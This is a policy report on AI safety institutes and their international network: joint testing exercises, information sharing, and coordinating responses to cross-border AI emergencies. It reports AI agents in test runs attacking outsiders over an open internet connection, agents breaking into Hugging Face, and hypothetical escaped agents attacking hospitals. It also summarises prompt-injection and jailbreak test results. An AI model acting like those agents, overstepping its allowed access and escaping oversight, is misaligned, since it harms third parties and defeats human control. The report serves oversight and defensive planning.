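But closing the institutes would remove only a small part of this risk. UK AISI's incident came from 122 runs, while about 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in one attack, and Anthropic had hundreds of millions of transcripts to search. Companies would keep testing and training agents, and governments would know less about the results. It would be more sensible for developers to give models without safeguards only to institutes that can monitor tests live and block outside connections. Other institutes could still test the safeguards on public models.

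Others could reasonably see UK AISI's openness as the better lesson. Within a week it published the number of unsanctioned actions and admitted its own mistakes, including the faulty prompts and the missing monitor. It then shared its transcripts with Anthropic and arranged for METR to review them. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic said on the day of the disclosure that the incident showed the need to discuss how to test such agents safely.

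UK AISI wasn't the fastest to go public, though. OpenAI did so two days after its alert, and later reported frankly that its staff had missed warnings. Hugging Face published before it knew who had attacked it, added a detailed timeline on 27 July and then corrected some of what it had published, as *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* describes. That is a good model for an emergency, when other possible victims need a rough warning immediately more than a polished report later. UK AISI was also somewhat generous to itself in describing the incident as part of a "controlled evaluation", since the agents had access to the open internet and nobody was watching them live.

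The institute also chose to disclose the incident publicly. A different director, or a minister worried about embarrassment, might have told GitHub privately and published nothing. CAISI's reports already depend on the White House's approval, so it might not be free to make the same disclosure. Governments could remove this doubt by requiring institutes to publish a first account of any serious incident of their own within, say, seven days, except for details that would help attackers.

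UK AISI's reputation seems to have survived. In November, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) still called it highly effective. Cavanaugh and Camilleri were more worried about its access to models. In September the White House had asked leading developers to withhold new models from UK AISI until American agencies had reviewed them, and the institute regained access only after 17 days. There is no public evidence that the July incident prompted the request. By November OpenAI was again giving the institute an unreleased model with its cyber safeguards off.

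## How does the international network work, and what has it produced?

In September 2026, the White House asked AI developers to withhold new models from UK AISI. At the time, Britain was coordinating the Network and the United States was a member. Membership in the Network did not entitle UK AISI to the models. Its members have agreed to cooperate on the science of testing AI, but none of their agreements is binding.

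### How the Network began

At the Seoul summit on 21 May 2024, ten countries and the EU signed the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). They expressed a "shared ambition" to develop a network and said their cooperation "may include" exchanging evaluations, sharing information about models and monitoring "AI harms and safety incidents".

Germany and Italy signed in Seoul but did not become founding members. In September 2024, the US government announced that Kenya would be the last country to join for the time being, according to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) by the Washington think tank CSIS. The ten members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

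The network's members first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Their *Mission statement* (2024) describes them as "technical organisations". A fact sheet from the U.S. Department of Commerce lists the four areas they chose to work on: safety research, best practices for testing, common approaches to tasks such as interpreting test results, and inclusion and information-sharing.

Governments and charities also pledged more than $11 million, mostly for research on the risks of AI-generated content, such as fraud and fake sexual images. The total includes only one year of Australia's and South Korea's annual pledges. The United States was to provide $3.8 million through its aid agency, USAID, for work on safe and responsible AI in partner countries, including some of this research. The Trump administration closed USAID in 2025. The pledges were for separate national and charitable programmes,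 so they did not give the Network its own budget.

### Who runs it?

The US institute was the Network's first chair. The members left the details of governance and the frequency of meetings to be discussed in San Francisco. Britain took over in December 2025 with the title of Network Coordinator. The Network has no known secretariat or common budget, and members use their own staff and computers for joint work.

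The network's members have met roughly twice a year, usually in a city where many AI researchers were already gathering. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) mentions a meeting in Vancouver in July 2025, when a large machine-learning conference was taking place there. The members met beside similar conferences in San Diego that December and in Seoul in July 2026, and they planned another meeting at India's AI summit in February 2026. Meeting at these events is cheap and lets the institutes talk to outside researchers, but the meetings are scientific and their dates are fixed months in advance.

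### Why "safety" left the name

In San Diego, the members confirmed the Network's change of name from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science. The trade press immediately noticed that "safety" was gone, as in MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’*. The British government explained the change a few days after the meeting in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. NIST published the American account two months later in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026).

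| | British statement, December 2025 | American statement, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of the Network | Established in November 2024, with no founder named | "Founded by" the US institute in November 2024 |
| Purpose | Shared ways of measuring advanced AI, which build public trust and so help people adopt it | Technical practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence" |
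| The country's own role | To coordinate, and to help partners develop rigorous tests | To "advocate for U.S. interests" and for sound measurement science |

Apart from the Network's old name, neither statement contains the word "safety".

One reading is that the members scaled back their aims. In 2024 they wanted a common understanding of AI safety risks "and mitigations", meaning ways to reduce those risks. An institute that only measures can report that a model is good at hacking, but others must decide what to do about it.

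The other reading is that the members narrowed the Network to what they could still agree on. Britain and the United States had already removed "safety" from their own institutes' names. The United States had also stayed out of the Network's mid-2025 testing exercise, but it hosted the San Diego meeting five months later. The Network would be much less useful without the United States, where most leading models are made.

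The second reading fits the members' daily work better, because their joint exercises had been about measurement from the start. But a member that wants to discuss how to contain a dangerous model, not just how to measure it, now has a weaker case for putting that on the agenda. The American wording could also undermine any warning the Network issued about a Chinese model, because Beijing could point to the aim of countering "authoritarian influence" and dismiss the finding as political.

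### The joint testing exercises

The Network has published three joint testing exercises, in which several institutes run the same evaluation on the same models and compare methods and results.

| | Pilot, late 2024 | Languages, early 2025 | Agents, mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders | United States, UK, Singapore | Singapore, Japan, UK | Singapore, UK |
| Other named participants | None | Australia, Canada, EU, France, Kenya, South Korea, United States | Australia, Canada, EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea |
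| Models tested | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B | Two unnamed models on fraud and data leaks, two unnamed open models on hacking |
| Main tasks | Mathematics, reading and exam questions | Harmful requests in ten languages | 156 fraud and leak tasks in each of nine languages; 119 hacking tasks |

The pilot's three leaders presented it as a proof of concept in *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*. They used an open model from Meta and, according to notes by Korea AISI, three public benchmarks: GSM8K (school mathematics), SQuAD 2.0 (questions about a passage of text) and MMMLU (exam questions in many languages). The model did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili. More usefully, the pilot showed that small differences in how the institutes ran a test could change the score.

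Vij, Chua and colleagues describe the second exercise in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026). The institutes translated over 6,000 prompts about privacy, violent crime, other crime and intellectual property, along with attempts to trick a model into ignoring its rules (jailbreaks). Human reviewers judged 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable on average, and 73.7% of the other's. Most safeguards were slightly weaker outside English, but privacy safeguards were weaker in English. Safeguards were weakest against jailbreaks, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili at least one model handled only about half of them acceptably.

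The third exercise tested agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes three kinds of fraud and leak task. In some, the user asked for something harmful, such as a fake passport. In others, the request was innocent but a file contained hidden instructions to send the user's money or private data to a stranger. The rest were ambiguous or risky without the user realising it. For example, a user might ask an agent to post tweets from a file, not knowing that one of the tweets contained a password.

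The agents' tools were simulated, so their actions had no effect on the real world. The larger model passed 46% of the tasks on average and the smaller one 23%, both far below the scores for chat in the previous exercise. The comparison is rough because the models and tasks were different, but it suggests that safeguards built for conversation work less well once a model can act.

For the hacking tasks, UK AISI, the EU AI Office and Australia tested two models on 40 professional-level puzzles from the Cybench benchmark and 79 easier ones from Intercode. They ran each task ten times and varied one setting at a time. Changing the prompt or removing a tool made little difference. Raising the limit on how much text the models could process from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens produced almost no extra successes. Seah and colleagues caution that this may not hold for more capable models.

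*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found no fourth exercise on this scale published by October 2026. Members have instead worked in pairs. Singapore AISI's *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* reports a joint test with South Korea of whether agents leak sensitive data in jobs such as customer service. The two institutes agreed on the main features of the agents and on how to score them, but each built its own test environment to see whether that affected the findings. Britain and the United States, as described earlier, tested Kimi K3 together within days of its release, which suggests that two institutes can move much faster than ten.

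### What the disagreements revealed

The institutes used AI models as judges because people could not easily mark thousands of answers. In the second exercise, the judge disagreed with human reviewers on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15% of the Telugu answers. In a typical mistake, a user had a lock of hair from a named man and asked whether it could be used for a DNA test. The model explained what the test would need and recommended legal advice. The AI judge accepted the answer because it contained a warning, but the human reviewer rejected it because it still helped the user.

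Agents were harder to judge than chatbots. Depending on the language, one judge disagreed with people on 15% to 36% of tasks and the other on 23% to 41%. The judges were usually too lenient, but were too strict in Mandarin. A government that relied on such a judge overnight might believe that an agent had refused a dangerous task when the agent had already carried out half of it.

Human reviewers also disagreed over whether sending a patient's details to a doctor without removing the name was a leak. Canada's reviewers found that a prompt about infringing the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* made no sense under Canadian law, because the copyright had expired there in 2016.

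A single score can also obscure why an agent failed. The rules counted it as a fail whether an agent leaked a password or couldn't use its tools well enough to finish an innocent but ambiguous task. Incompetence could also make an agent look safe. Both agents resisted hidden instructions better in Farsi than in English, but the Canadian team thought this was because the agents were bad at following instructions in Farsi. The team expects agents to become less safe in Farsi as they get better at the language. The French team concluded that a pass rate covering all three kinds of task was extremely difficult to interpret.

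Chance also had a large effect on the results. On Intercode, one model solved 45 of the 79 tasks in some of its ten attempts but not others. Two institutes that each ran every task once would have got different results. Yet the fraud and leak results come from one run for each model and language.

Some discrepancies look like ordinary mistakes. The French team gives the larger agent's pass rate in English as 60%, while the Canadian team gives it as 57.1%, apparently from the same run. The difference of four or five tasks may be because the teams treated unclassifiable answers differently. Seah and colleagues' analysis of the hacking tests shows that Model E did worse when its output was more random, while Model F barely changed, but their list of key findings swaps the two models. This could mislead an official who reads only the key findings in an emergency.

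### Who can repeat a test?

Adan and colleagues used the published reports to work out what each institute did. Britain and Singapore ran models in all three exercises, and Australia did so in two. The reports don't record Canada or Kenya running a model in any. Canada is rich, so a lack of money can't fully explain the difference. The members may also have chosen to divide the work this way, and the reports may leave out some of it.

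Kenya's role grew. In the second exercise its staff reviewed and analysed answers in Kiswahili, and in the third they also wrote ten new tasks on fraud, including phishing and impersonation. But Singapore ran those tasks and supplied the scoring method. The AI judges disagreed with people most often on Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. If an AI agent started trying to defraud Kenyan bank customers, Kenya's institute would be the best judge of its messages, but the institute might have to ask another member to run the tests.

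### The principles of February 2026

The San Diego meeting led to a short list of principles, which UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out. NIST calls the consensus "preliminary". The members agreed that evaluators should:

- decide what an evaluation is for before designing or running it;
- explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work;
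- choose settings that suit the purpose, such as a model's best possible performance or its typical performance;
- check the quality of results, for example by reading transcripts;
- describe each evaluation separately;
- make the main findings understandable to non-specialists;
- give the uncertainty in their results and make tests realistic;
- consider different languages and cultures.

Few evaluators would object to these principles, but several address problems that the exercises had exposed. An institute can also cite the official agreement when a minister wants one simple number at short notice.

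The members left five questions open. They had not settled whether every evaluation should start from a theory of how the measured ability could cause harm, or what to test first when money and time are short. They also disagreed about how flexible a standard report should be. They accepted that evaluators should test whole AI systems, including the tools and software around a model, but did not know how best to do so. The last question was what evaluators should share and what they should keep secret.

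### The guide of July 2026

The members had completed their first best-practice document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, by the time they met in Seoul in July 2026. They wrote it for outside evaluators, such as a testing firm that a bank might hire, and it covers existing tests that a computer can mark. It leaves out most of what a government would want to know about in a crisis: tests of agents and safeguards, tests of what a model tends to do, studies of how much a model helps people carry out a task, and how to interpret results.

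Evaluators often try different prompts to get the best out of a model, and the guide warns them not to report a score from the same questions they used to choose the prompt. If an evaluator tries 20 prompts on 100 questions, and the model's true success rate is 50% with every prompt, each score will vary by about five percentage points through luck. If the scores vary independently, the best of the 20 will be about 59% on average, although no prompt is better than any other.

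The guide's remedy is to divide the questions into three separate sets. Evaluators use two to five questions for a first look, 70% to 80% for tuning, and the remaining 20% to 30% only for the final result. This works well for a large benchmark, but with a small one like Cybench it would leave only 8 to 12 tasks for the final score. If a model solved 5 out of 10, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 19% to 81%. According to the guide, the percentages are a rule of thumb and the number of questions matters more.

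Another recommendation is to check AI judges against people on a representative sample. For example, if a judge marks 900 of a model's answers as harmless, but people recheck a random 100 of them and find 20 harmful, the true number of harmless answers among the 900 is probably closer to 720. The joint exercises show why this check is worth the few hours it takes.

The guide also advises evaluators to check that a model is set up properly by first running a few questions and comparing the scores with published ones. The same model can perform worse on one company's computers than on another's, for instance because the first company has stored the model's weights less precisely to save memory. The check would be useful in a crisis, when an institute might receive a hastily installed copy and wrongly conclude that the model was harmless. For an unreleased model, though, the only scores to compare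 with may be the developer's own.

UK AISI, the Network's coordinator, evidently had trouble applying a precaution that it was recommending to others. To stop models from cheating, the guide recommends turning off internet access wherever a test doesn't need it. UK AISI presented the guide on 23 July in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Two days later, agents in its own cyber tests began attacking outsiders over an open internet connection. However, the guide wasn't written for tests of agents, and the evaluators had wanted the agents to be able to download tools.

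Three members also published papers on questions left open in February. Singapore wrote about testing whole systems, and Canada about what evaluators should share. The French paper, on priorities, is the most useful for an emergency. It recommends first working out what decision a test will inform and which results would change it, then running quick tests and going deeper only if they find something. Officials deciding whether to disconnect a hospital system could already use that advice. The members plan further guidance, with particular attention to agents, which caused the incidents of 2026.

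### What could a crisis responder use?

The most useful thing the Network has produced for a crisis may be the relationships among its evaluators. Seventy people from nine institutions contributed to the third exercise, including all seven South Koreans and all four Kenyans who had worked on the second. An evaluator in Seoul who sees an agent behaving strangely probably knows whom to ask in London or Singapore, and they have already argued about what counts as a failure.

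They could also compare results more quickly than teams that had never worked together. Several institutes have used Inspect, UK AISI's testing software, and Moonshot, Singapore's equivalent. If the British institute found that an escaped agent could break into a certain kind of server and the Australian institute found that it couldn't, they would know to check for differences in the number of attempts and the limits on the agent, and for faults in the test environment, before telling ministers that the evidence conflicted.

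The exercises have not tested how members would work under pressure. The third was scheduled to run over several months, from April to July 2025, according to Korea AISI's notes. No exercise is known to have used an unreleased model or one with its safeguards removed, so the members haven't practised the most sensitive kind of cooperation as a group.

The Network's published agreements also do not require members to tell each other about incidents, and they contain no emergency procedure. An institute that learns of an escaped AI agent may call its colleagues abroad immediately, or it may wait until its own government has approved a statement. In 2024, the Seoul signatories mentioned monitoring incidents, but the subject does not appear in the four areas of work chosen in San Francisco, the eight principles of February 2026 or the guide that followed in July.

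## What can the institutes tell one another?

An evaluator who calls a colleague abroad about an escaped agent has to decide how much to say. The addresses of the machines the agent has used might help the colleague find it. The prompt that made the agent ignore its rules might help too, but anyone who obtained that prompt could make other copies of the model misbehave. The evaluator may also have signed a contract with the developer that forbids any mention of the model.

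### Eight kinds of information

The table sorts information an institute might have by how a partner could use it in a crisis and what could go wrong if it leaked.

| Information | Use to a partner in a crisis | Harm if it leaks |
|---|---|---|
| General testing methods | Understand and compare another institute's results | Almost none |
| Test software | Start testing within hours | Little, though attackers could use it to improve their own agents |
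| Test questions | Repeat a test exactly | Developers could train models on them, and some would teach attackers something |
| Results on released models | Decide which services to protect first | Attackers learn which model to choose |
| Results on unreleased models | Prepare before the launch | Competitors learn a company's plans, and spies learn which model is worth stealing |
| Details of safeguards and their failures | Check whether the same trick works on models used at home | Attackers can use the trick until the developer fixes it |
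| Incident reports | Search their own networks for the same agent or flaw | Attackers learn about weak points at the victim or the developer |
| Intelligence | Learn who is behind an attack | The agency may lose its source, and the country an advantage over its rivals |

Test questions are sensitive because a leak can make the results misleading. The Network's July 2026 guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, warns that a model trained on a test's questions may score higher than it would on new ones. After a leak, a high score on dangerous biology could therefore be a false alarm. A dishonest developer could also train its model to refuse exactly those questions so that it looked safe. In both cases the institutes would need a new test, possibly during an emergency.

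The harm from a leak usually shrinks with time. A way around a model's safeguards is most dangerous before the developer fixes it, and test results for an unreleased model lose much of their commercial value when the model launches. An institute that keeps information secret should therefore decide at the outset when it will review that choice.

Canada's institute published a paper in July on what evaluators should share. According to UK AISI, the paper recommends being as open as possible about an evaluation's purpose and methods, but withholding weapons-related and cyber datasets and details of jailbreaks. That is a sensible rule for publication, but governments can tell each other more because they choose who receives the information.

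### What the 2025 proposal recommends

*Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) looks at what the British and American institutes should pass to the rest of the Network. Those two had the best access to leading developers, so they largely controlled what the other members could learn.

Thurnherr thinks both institutes would gain from sharing information. Common standards would spare companies from conflicting demands and give them less reason to move to the country with the weakest rules. Partners could also build on unfinished research instead of repeating it, and might cooperate more readily with institutes that had been open with them.

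Thurnherr proposes two questions for weighing these benefits against the dangers. Does the information include company secrets? If it leaked, could it help someone build more capable AI or threaten national security? If both answers are no, the institutes should share the information with the whole Network. If either is yes, they should withhold it from the Network for now, although they might still tell a trusted ally. They should decide less clear cases one by one.

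| Thurnherr's category | Recommendation | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| "No brainers" | Share by default | Lessons on running an institute, standards for testing and managing risk, test software, definitions of AI incidents |
| "Gray area" | Decide case by case | Early research, detailed test methods, forecasts of AI abilities, results on released models |
| "High trust" | Withhold from the Network, perhaps tell an ally | Results on unreleased models, access to those models, model weights, reports of cyber incidents at AI companies |

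The main worry about sharing information on unreleased models is that a leak would make companies lose trust in the institutes. Research meant to improve safety can also be risky to share. Evaluators develop ways to get the best performance out of a model to find out whether it can do something dangerous, and these methods would also work for criminals.

The framework is less suited to a crisis because it doesn't account for the harm that withholding information would do. Suppose criminals have stolen a model and are using it against power companies in six countries. A report on the theft counts as "high trust", so most members wouldn't receive it by default, even though the criminals already know everything in it.

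Thurnherr accepts that a less detailed report could go to more members, and that future work should split the categories further. In an emergency, an institute would have to split individual documents. For example, an incident report might contain the addresses of the attacking machines, which every member needs within the hour, and a description of the developer's unpatched security flaw, which few members need.

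Sharing can also make the institutes too alike, which Thurnherr calls a research "monoculture". Several institutes use Inspect, which is UK AISI software. If a fault in Inspect made a dangerous agent look harmless, three institutes might all reach the same wrong answer, and ministers would find it more convincing because the institutes agreed.

### A dangerous biological finding

Suppose UK AISI is testing an American company's new model three weeks before launch. It finds that the model gives novices real help with a dangerous biological task. The company's safeguards normally block such requests, but the evaluators get around them in an afternoon. The company plans to keep the weights private. The institute could share what it knows in this order:

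1. It tells the developer immediately and hands over everything, including the transcripts and the way around the safeguards. Only the developer can fix the model or postpone the launch. The institute also asks who already has access, because the danger is more urgent if customers are using an early version.
2. On the same day, without waiting for the developer's reply, it tells its own government. A few biosecurity specialists with security clearances check whether the model's answers would work in practice. Ministers get a one-page summary with the launch date and the institute's level of confidence, but no transcripts.
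3. Within about a day, it gives CAISSI enough detail to repeat the test. American officials have more influence over an American company, and a second test could reveal a mistake in the first.
4. Once the specialists have confirmed the finding, it sends all Network members a short warning. This says roughly when the model is due, what kind of danger it poses and what governments can do at home, such as asking companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen orders more carefully. It leaves out the task and the way around the safeguards.
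5. After the developer has fixed the safeguards, it publishes a general account. It keeps the test questions secret so that it can use them on the next model.

Under Thurnherr's default rule, the institute would stop after telling CAISSI, because the results concern an unreleased model. The short warning contains few company secrets and nothing that would help someone make a weapon, but it reveals that there is a model worth stealing, so it belongs in the "gray area". The other governments could make good use of nearly three weeks' notice, which is a strong reason to send the warning.

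If the launch were two days away, or the company were about to publish the weights, the institute should warn all members at the same time as CAISSI and say that the finding was unconfirmed. If the specialists concluded that the model's answers were wrong, the institute would have to tell everyone it had warned.

### Contracts, clearances and coloured labels

UK AISI could follow this plan only if its agreement with the developer allowed it. The memorandum on AI safety that Britain and the United States signed in April 2024 doesn't override such agreements. According to the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), the two institutes intend to share information across all their activities, but only "in accordance with national laws and regulations, and contracts". If the developer's contract barred UK AISI from telling foreign governments, the institute would have to ask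 permission before calling CAISSI. Any exception in the contract for urgent danger should therefore list the partners the institute may tell.

The American government accepts similar restrictions under the June 2026 order on model reviews. Its early access is subject to confidentiality, intellectual-property and nondisclosure protections, as Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026) explains. The order lets officials share their assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate", so it is unclear what a foreign institute could expect to see.

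State secrets are even harder to share. Because the June order's benchmark is classified, a foreign evaluator without a clearance that the US government recognises can't examine the tests or find out why a model crossed the threshold. Vetting someone for a high clearance often takes months, so an institute has to choose its people well before a crisis. A cleared evaluator who learns of a danger to hospitals still can't freely warn them. Intelligence agencies often write a second, less sensitive version of a report for a wider audience, and an institute could do the same for every severe finding.

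Agreements between two countries can settle some of these questions in advance. The 2024 memorandum also provided for common testing methods, at least one joint test of a publicly available model and possible staff exchanges. The two governments later signed a broader technology memorandum, which the law firm Pinsent Masons describes as covering AI, quantum computing and civil nuclear power.

In September 2026, despite both memoranda, the White House asked developers to keep new models from UK AISI. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior official said the administration wanted to secure American systems before the models went to partners. Anthropic had already released Mythos 5.1 only to a set of American organisations and had not given it to UK AISI.

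If the biological model had been due while the White House's request was in force, UK AISI wouldn't have had the model and so would have had no finding to share.

On 13 October 2026 Britain and Canada renewed their partnership. In the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), the two countries promise regular exchanges on frontier models and emerging risks, and say they will explore coordinated evaluations. They will send sensitive reports through the channels of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States. These are already secure and in daily use, which is a great advantage in an emergency. But only four of the Network's ten members belong to the alliance, so an institute in Paris or Seoul would need another route.

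For material that isn't a state secret, cyber responders have a simpler tool, the Traffic Light Protocol. The sender puts one of four labels on a document:

- Red means that only the people who receive it may know.
- Amber lets them tell colleagues and clients who need the information to protect themselves. A stricter version excludes the clients.
- Green lets them tell others in their professional community, but not the public.
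- Clear means that anyone may pass it on.

In the biological example, the warning to all members might be marked amber and the final public account marked clear. The transcripts would be marked red at least, and the government might well classify them.

A label takes seconds to add, and recipients don't need a clearance to read the document. But the label has no legal force of its own and doesn't encrypt anything, so it works only if recipients respect it. An amber label can also be ambiguous. A security firm's clients are easy to identify, but Kenya's institute might not know whether it could share an amber warning with the health ministry. The members could settle this now by listing the agencies in each country that count as clients.

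### A trusted few or all ten members?

One reason to share secrets with only a small group is the risk of leaks. Suppose each institute that receives a secret has an independent 2% chance of leaking it. If an institute tells all nine other members instead of one, the chance of at least one leak rises from 2% to about 17% (1 − 0.98^9). Most of the nine might have no use for the transcripts of a biological test, so sending them the transcripts would add risk for almost no benefit. Developers would probably also share less with an institute if they knew that nine others would see the results.

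Others see more room for openness. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) argues that even competing companies and countries often have a common interest in research on managing AI's risks, except where the research involves sensitive intellectual property. The report had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of the British, Japanese and South Korean institutes, the EU's AI Office and several Chinese research bodies. Its priorities include shared reporting of serious cyber incidents that involve AI.

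Wide sharing could benefit developers too. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) says that companies would prefer the institutes to harmonise their tests to some degree. It also suggests that institutes could specialise, for example with one concentrating on biological risks. Specialisation makes sharing more important, because if only one institute could judge a biological danger, the others would depend on it to tell them. The paper adds that the institutes would need secure systems for exchanging the data.

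Countries without frontier developers have a strong claim to be warned, since an AI agent can attack a bank in Nairobi as easily as one in New York. They may also see an attack first. If Kenya's institute hasn't been warned, it may take the first fraudulent messages for ordinary crime and not report them to anyone. A country can also lose its insider status. Thurnherr counts Britain, like the United States, as a country with frontier AI companies and privileged access to information, but the White House treated it as an outsider for 17 days.

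The two sides disagree less if they separate warnings from evidence. Kenya's institute can't repair an American model, so it gains little from learning how to bypass the model's safeguards. But it needs to know that criminals have found a way to do so, what their messages look like and whom to call. A leak of that warning would do limited harm, while withholding it could leave millions of bank customers unprotected. An institute should therefore send warnings to every member that could act on them, and evidence only to those that can check it or fix the problem.

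Even then, some warnings will reveal the evidence behind them. If only one company is about to launch a model, competitors could easily guess which company the institute means. The institute would then have to choose between annoying the developer and leaving some members uninformed. If the danger is severe, it should inform the members even if that annoys the developer.

### What have they shared so far?

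Most of what the institutes are known to have shared is in the first half of the table: testing methods, software, questions for joint exercises and results on released models. When the Network met in Seoul in July 2026, members also showed each other their evaluation tools and discussed problems they had encountered when testing agents.

The British and American institutes went further in late 2024, when they jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, then published the results. Two institutes can therefore work on an unreleased model together when the developer agrees, but there is no public example of the whole Network doing so.

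There is also no public evidence that members have used the Network to exchange intelligence, confidential incident reports or details of unfixed weaknesses in safeguards. They would normally keep such exchanges secret, so some may have taken place. But security agencies already have their own channels, such as the Five Eyes cyber partnership, which Britain and Canada used in June 2026 to urge organisations to act on the growing cyber risk from AI. If the most sensitive warnings go through such channels, the institutes in France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea, which are outside Five Eyes, may have to rely on their own countries' security agencies to pass them on.

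## Could the network coordinate a response to a cross-border emergency?

Suppose an AI agent gets out of an American company's test environment on a Saturday night, rents servers in Singapore and starts locking patient records at hospitals in France and Kenya. The company has the agent's logs, and a Singaporean cloud provider has the machines. The hospitals know only that their files won't open. All four countries belong to the Network, so this is about as easy a case as it could face, but its published agreements don't specify whom any of them should call.

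### What would the members need?

To respond together, governments need at least the five things in the table.

| Requirement | Nearest thing the Network has published | Is it enough? |
|---|---|---|
| A duty or habit of notifying | A 2024 statement that cooperation "may include" monitoring incidents | No, nobody has to report anything |
| Contacts on call | None, though evaluators know each other from joint tests | No |
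| A shared severity scale | Advice on measuring what models can do | No, it doesn't rate incidents |
| Agreement on who leads | Britain's role as coordinator of scientific work | No, the role includes no emergency powers |
| Rehearsal | Three joint testing exercises | No, none simulated an emergency |

So none of the five is publicly known to exist. Members may have private arrangements, but informal calls between evaluators would work only if the right person was awake and felt free to talk.

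The lack of a contact list would be the easiest gap to fill, as long as the list included backups. Suppose each member has one contact, who answers a night call within an hour 90% of the time. If contacts answer independently, the chance of reaching all nine other members within an hour is 0.9^9, or about 39%. A second contact for each member would raise it to 0.99^9, or about 91%.

Without a shared scale, countries could dangerously misunderstand each other's warnings, because existing scales run in opposite directions. Level 1 is the most serious warning under China's emergency law, while level 5 is the most serious on the American five-level scale for loss of control described earlier. An official used to the American scale could mistake a Chinese level 1 warning for the least serious kind.

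Choosing a leader is harder because no single government controls everything that matters. UN agencies divide the work before a disaster, with the World Health Organization (WHO) leading on health and the World Food Programme on logistics. The Network's members could do something similar. In the hospital case, the United States would get the facts about the agent from its developer, Singapore would handle the rented machines, and France and Kenya would look after their own hospitals.

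Somebody would still have to convene the calls and keep one agreed account of what had happened. The American government would know the most, but it might also want to protect a leading American company. A country without a stake in the developer would be a more credible chair.

### How do nuclear, health and cyber warnings travel?

Other fields have had to solve the same problem, and their systems differ in who sends a warning and how quickly.

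| | Nuclear accidents | Disease outbreaks | Cyber incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis | A 1986 treaty | The International Health Regulations, which bind almost every country | Mostly voluntary networks, with legal duties in the EU and elsewhere |
| Who sends the warning | The country responsible for the site | The country where the outbreak occurs | Any response team, including a company's |
| Deadline | Immediately | 24 hours after assessing the event | Usually none between teams |
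| Who receives it | Countries at risk and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | The WHO | Whichever teams the sender chooses |

Governments negotiated the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident after the Soviet Union failed to warn other countries about Chernobyl. A reactor there exploded on 26 April 1986. Two days later, its radiation set off an alarm when a worker was checked at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden. Moscow announced the accident that evening, and governments adopted the convention within five months.

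The convention applies when an accident could spread significant radiation to another country. The government responsible must report what happened, when and exactly where. It then sends updates on the likely cause, the weather, radiation readings and its plans to protect people. Every country names a contact who is available around the clock, and the IAEA runs regular exercises to test the system.

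An AI warning could use almost the same format. It would give the model's name and version, when the incident began, which machines were involved, what the agent could do and whether it was still spreading. Having a blank form ready would save time and help a tired official remember what to ask the developer.

Other features of the nuclear system don't apply to AI. A reactor stays in one place, and the government that licenses it can demand information from its operator. The most important evidence about an AI agent is on a company's servers, and CAISSI can't compel the company to hand it over. Sweden could also detect the Chernobyl accident with its own instruments, whereas Kenya can see what an agent does to Kenyan hospitals but can't examine a private model in California.

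An emergency caused by software also leaves governments less time to warn each other. Radiation from Chernobyl took about two days to set off an alarm in Sweden, and forecasters could estimate where the wind would carry it next. An AI agent can attack computers on three continents in the same minute, so warning only neighbouring countries isn't enough.

The health system is better suited to uncertainty. Officials must notify the WHO of an outbreak if it meets at least two of four criteria: its impact on public health is serious, it is unusual or unexpected, there is a significant risk that it will spread abroad, or there is a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade. They must do so even if they don't know the cause.

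A similar test might have helped in July 2026, when AI agents broke into Hugging Face. By 16 July the company knew the attack was unusual. It could also have spread abroad, because developers around the world download files from the platform. Yes answers on those two points would have been enough to trigger an international warning, four days before OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible.

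The WHO can also act on unofficial reports, such as a news story about an unexplained illness. It asks the government concerned to verify the report, and the government must send a first reply within 24 hours. An AI network should copy this, because a victim or a journalist may notice an incident before the developer does.

But the deadlines for reporting health emergencies are too long for AI emergencies. A government may take up to 48 hours to assess an urgent report and another 24 to notify the WHO. GPT-6.2 Astra could have completed its fastest run through UK AISI's hardest cyber range more than a dozen times in those three days.

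Countries that report promptly may also suffer for it. In November 2021 South Africa reported the Omicron variant of COVID-19 to the WHO, and within days Britain, the EU and the United States had restricted travel from southern Africa. A government might similarly hesitate to report a flaw in its country's leading AI model if it expected other countries to ban the model immediately. Members could reduce this fear by agreeing that a report alone would not justify a ban.

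Cyber response teams are the fastest of the three. Most countries have a national team, and several hundred teams from governments, companies and universities belong to an association called FIRST. In the hospital case, the French team could send the addresses of the attacking machines to its counterpart in Singapore, which could call the cloud provider. No minister would have to approve the message, and the provider might disconnect the machines within an hour.

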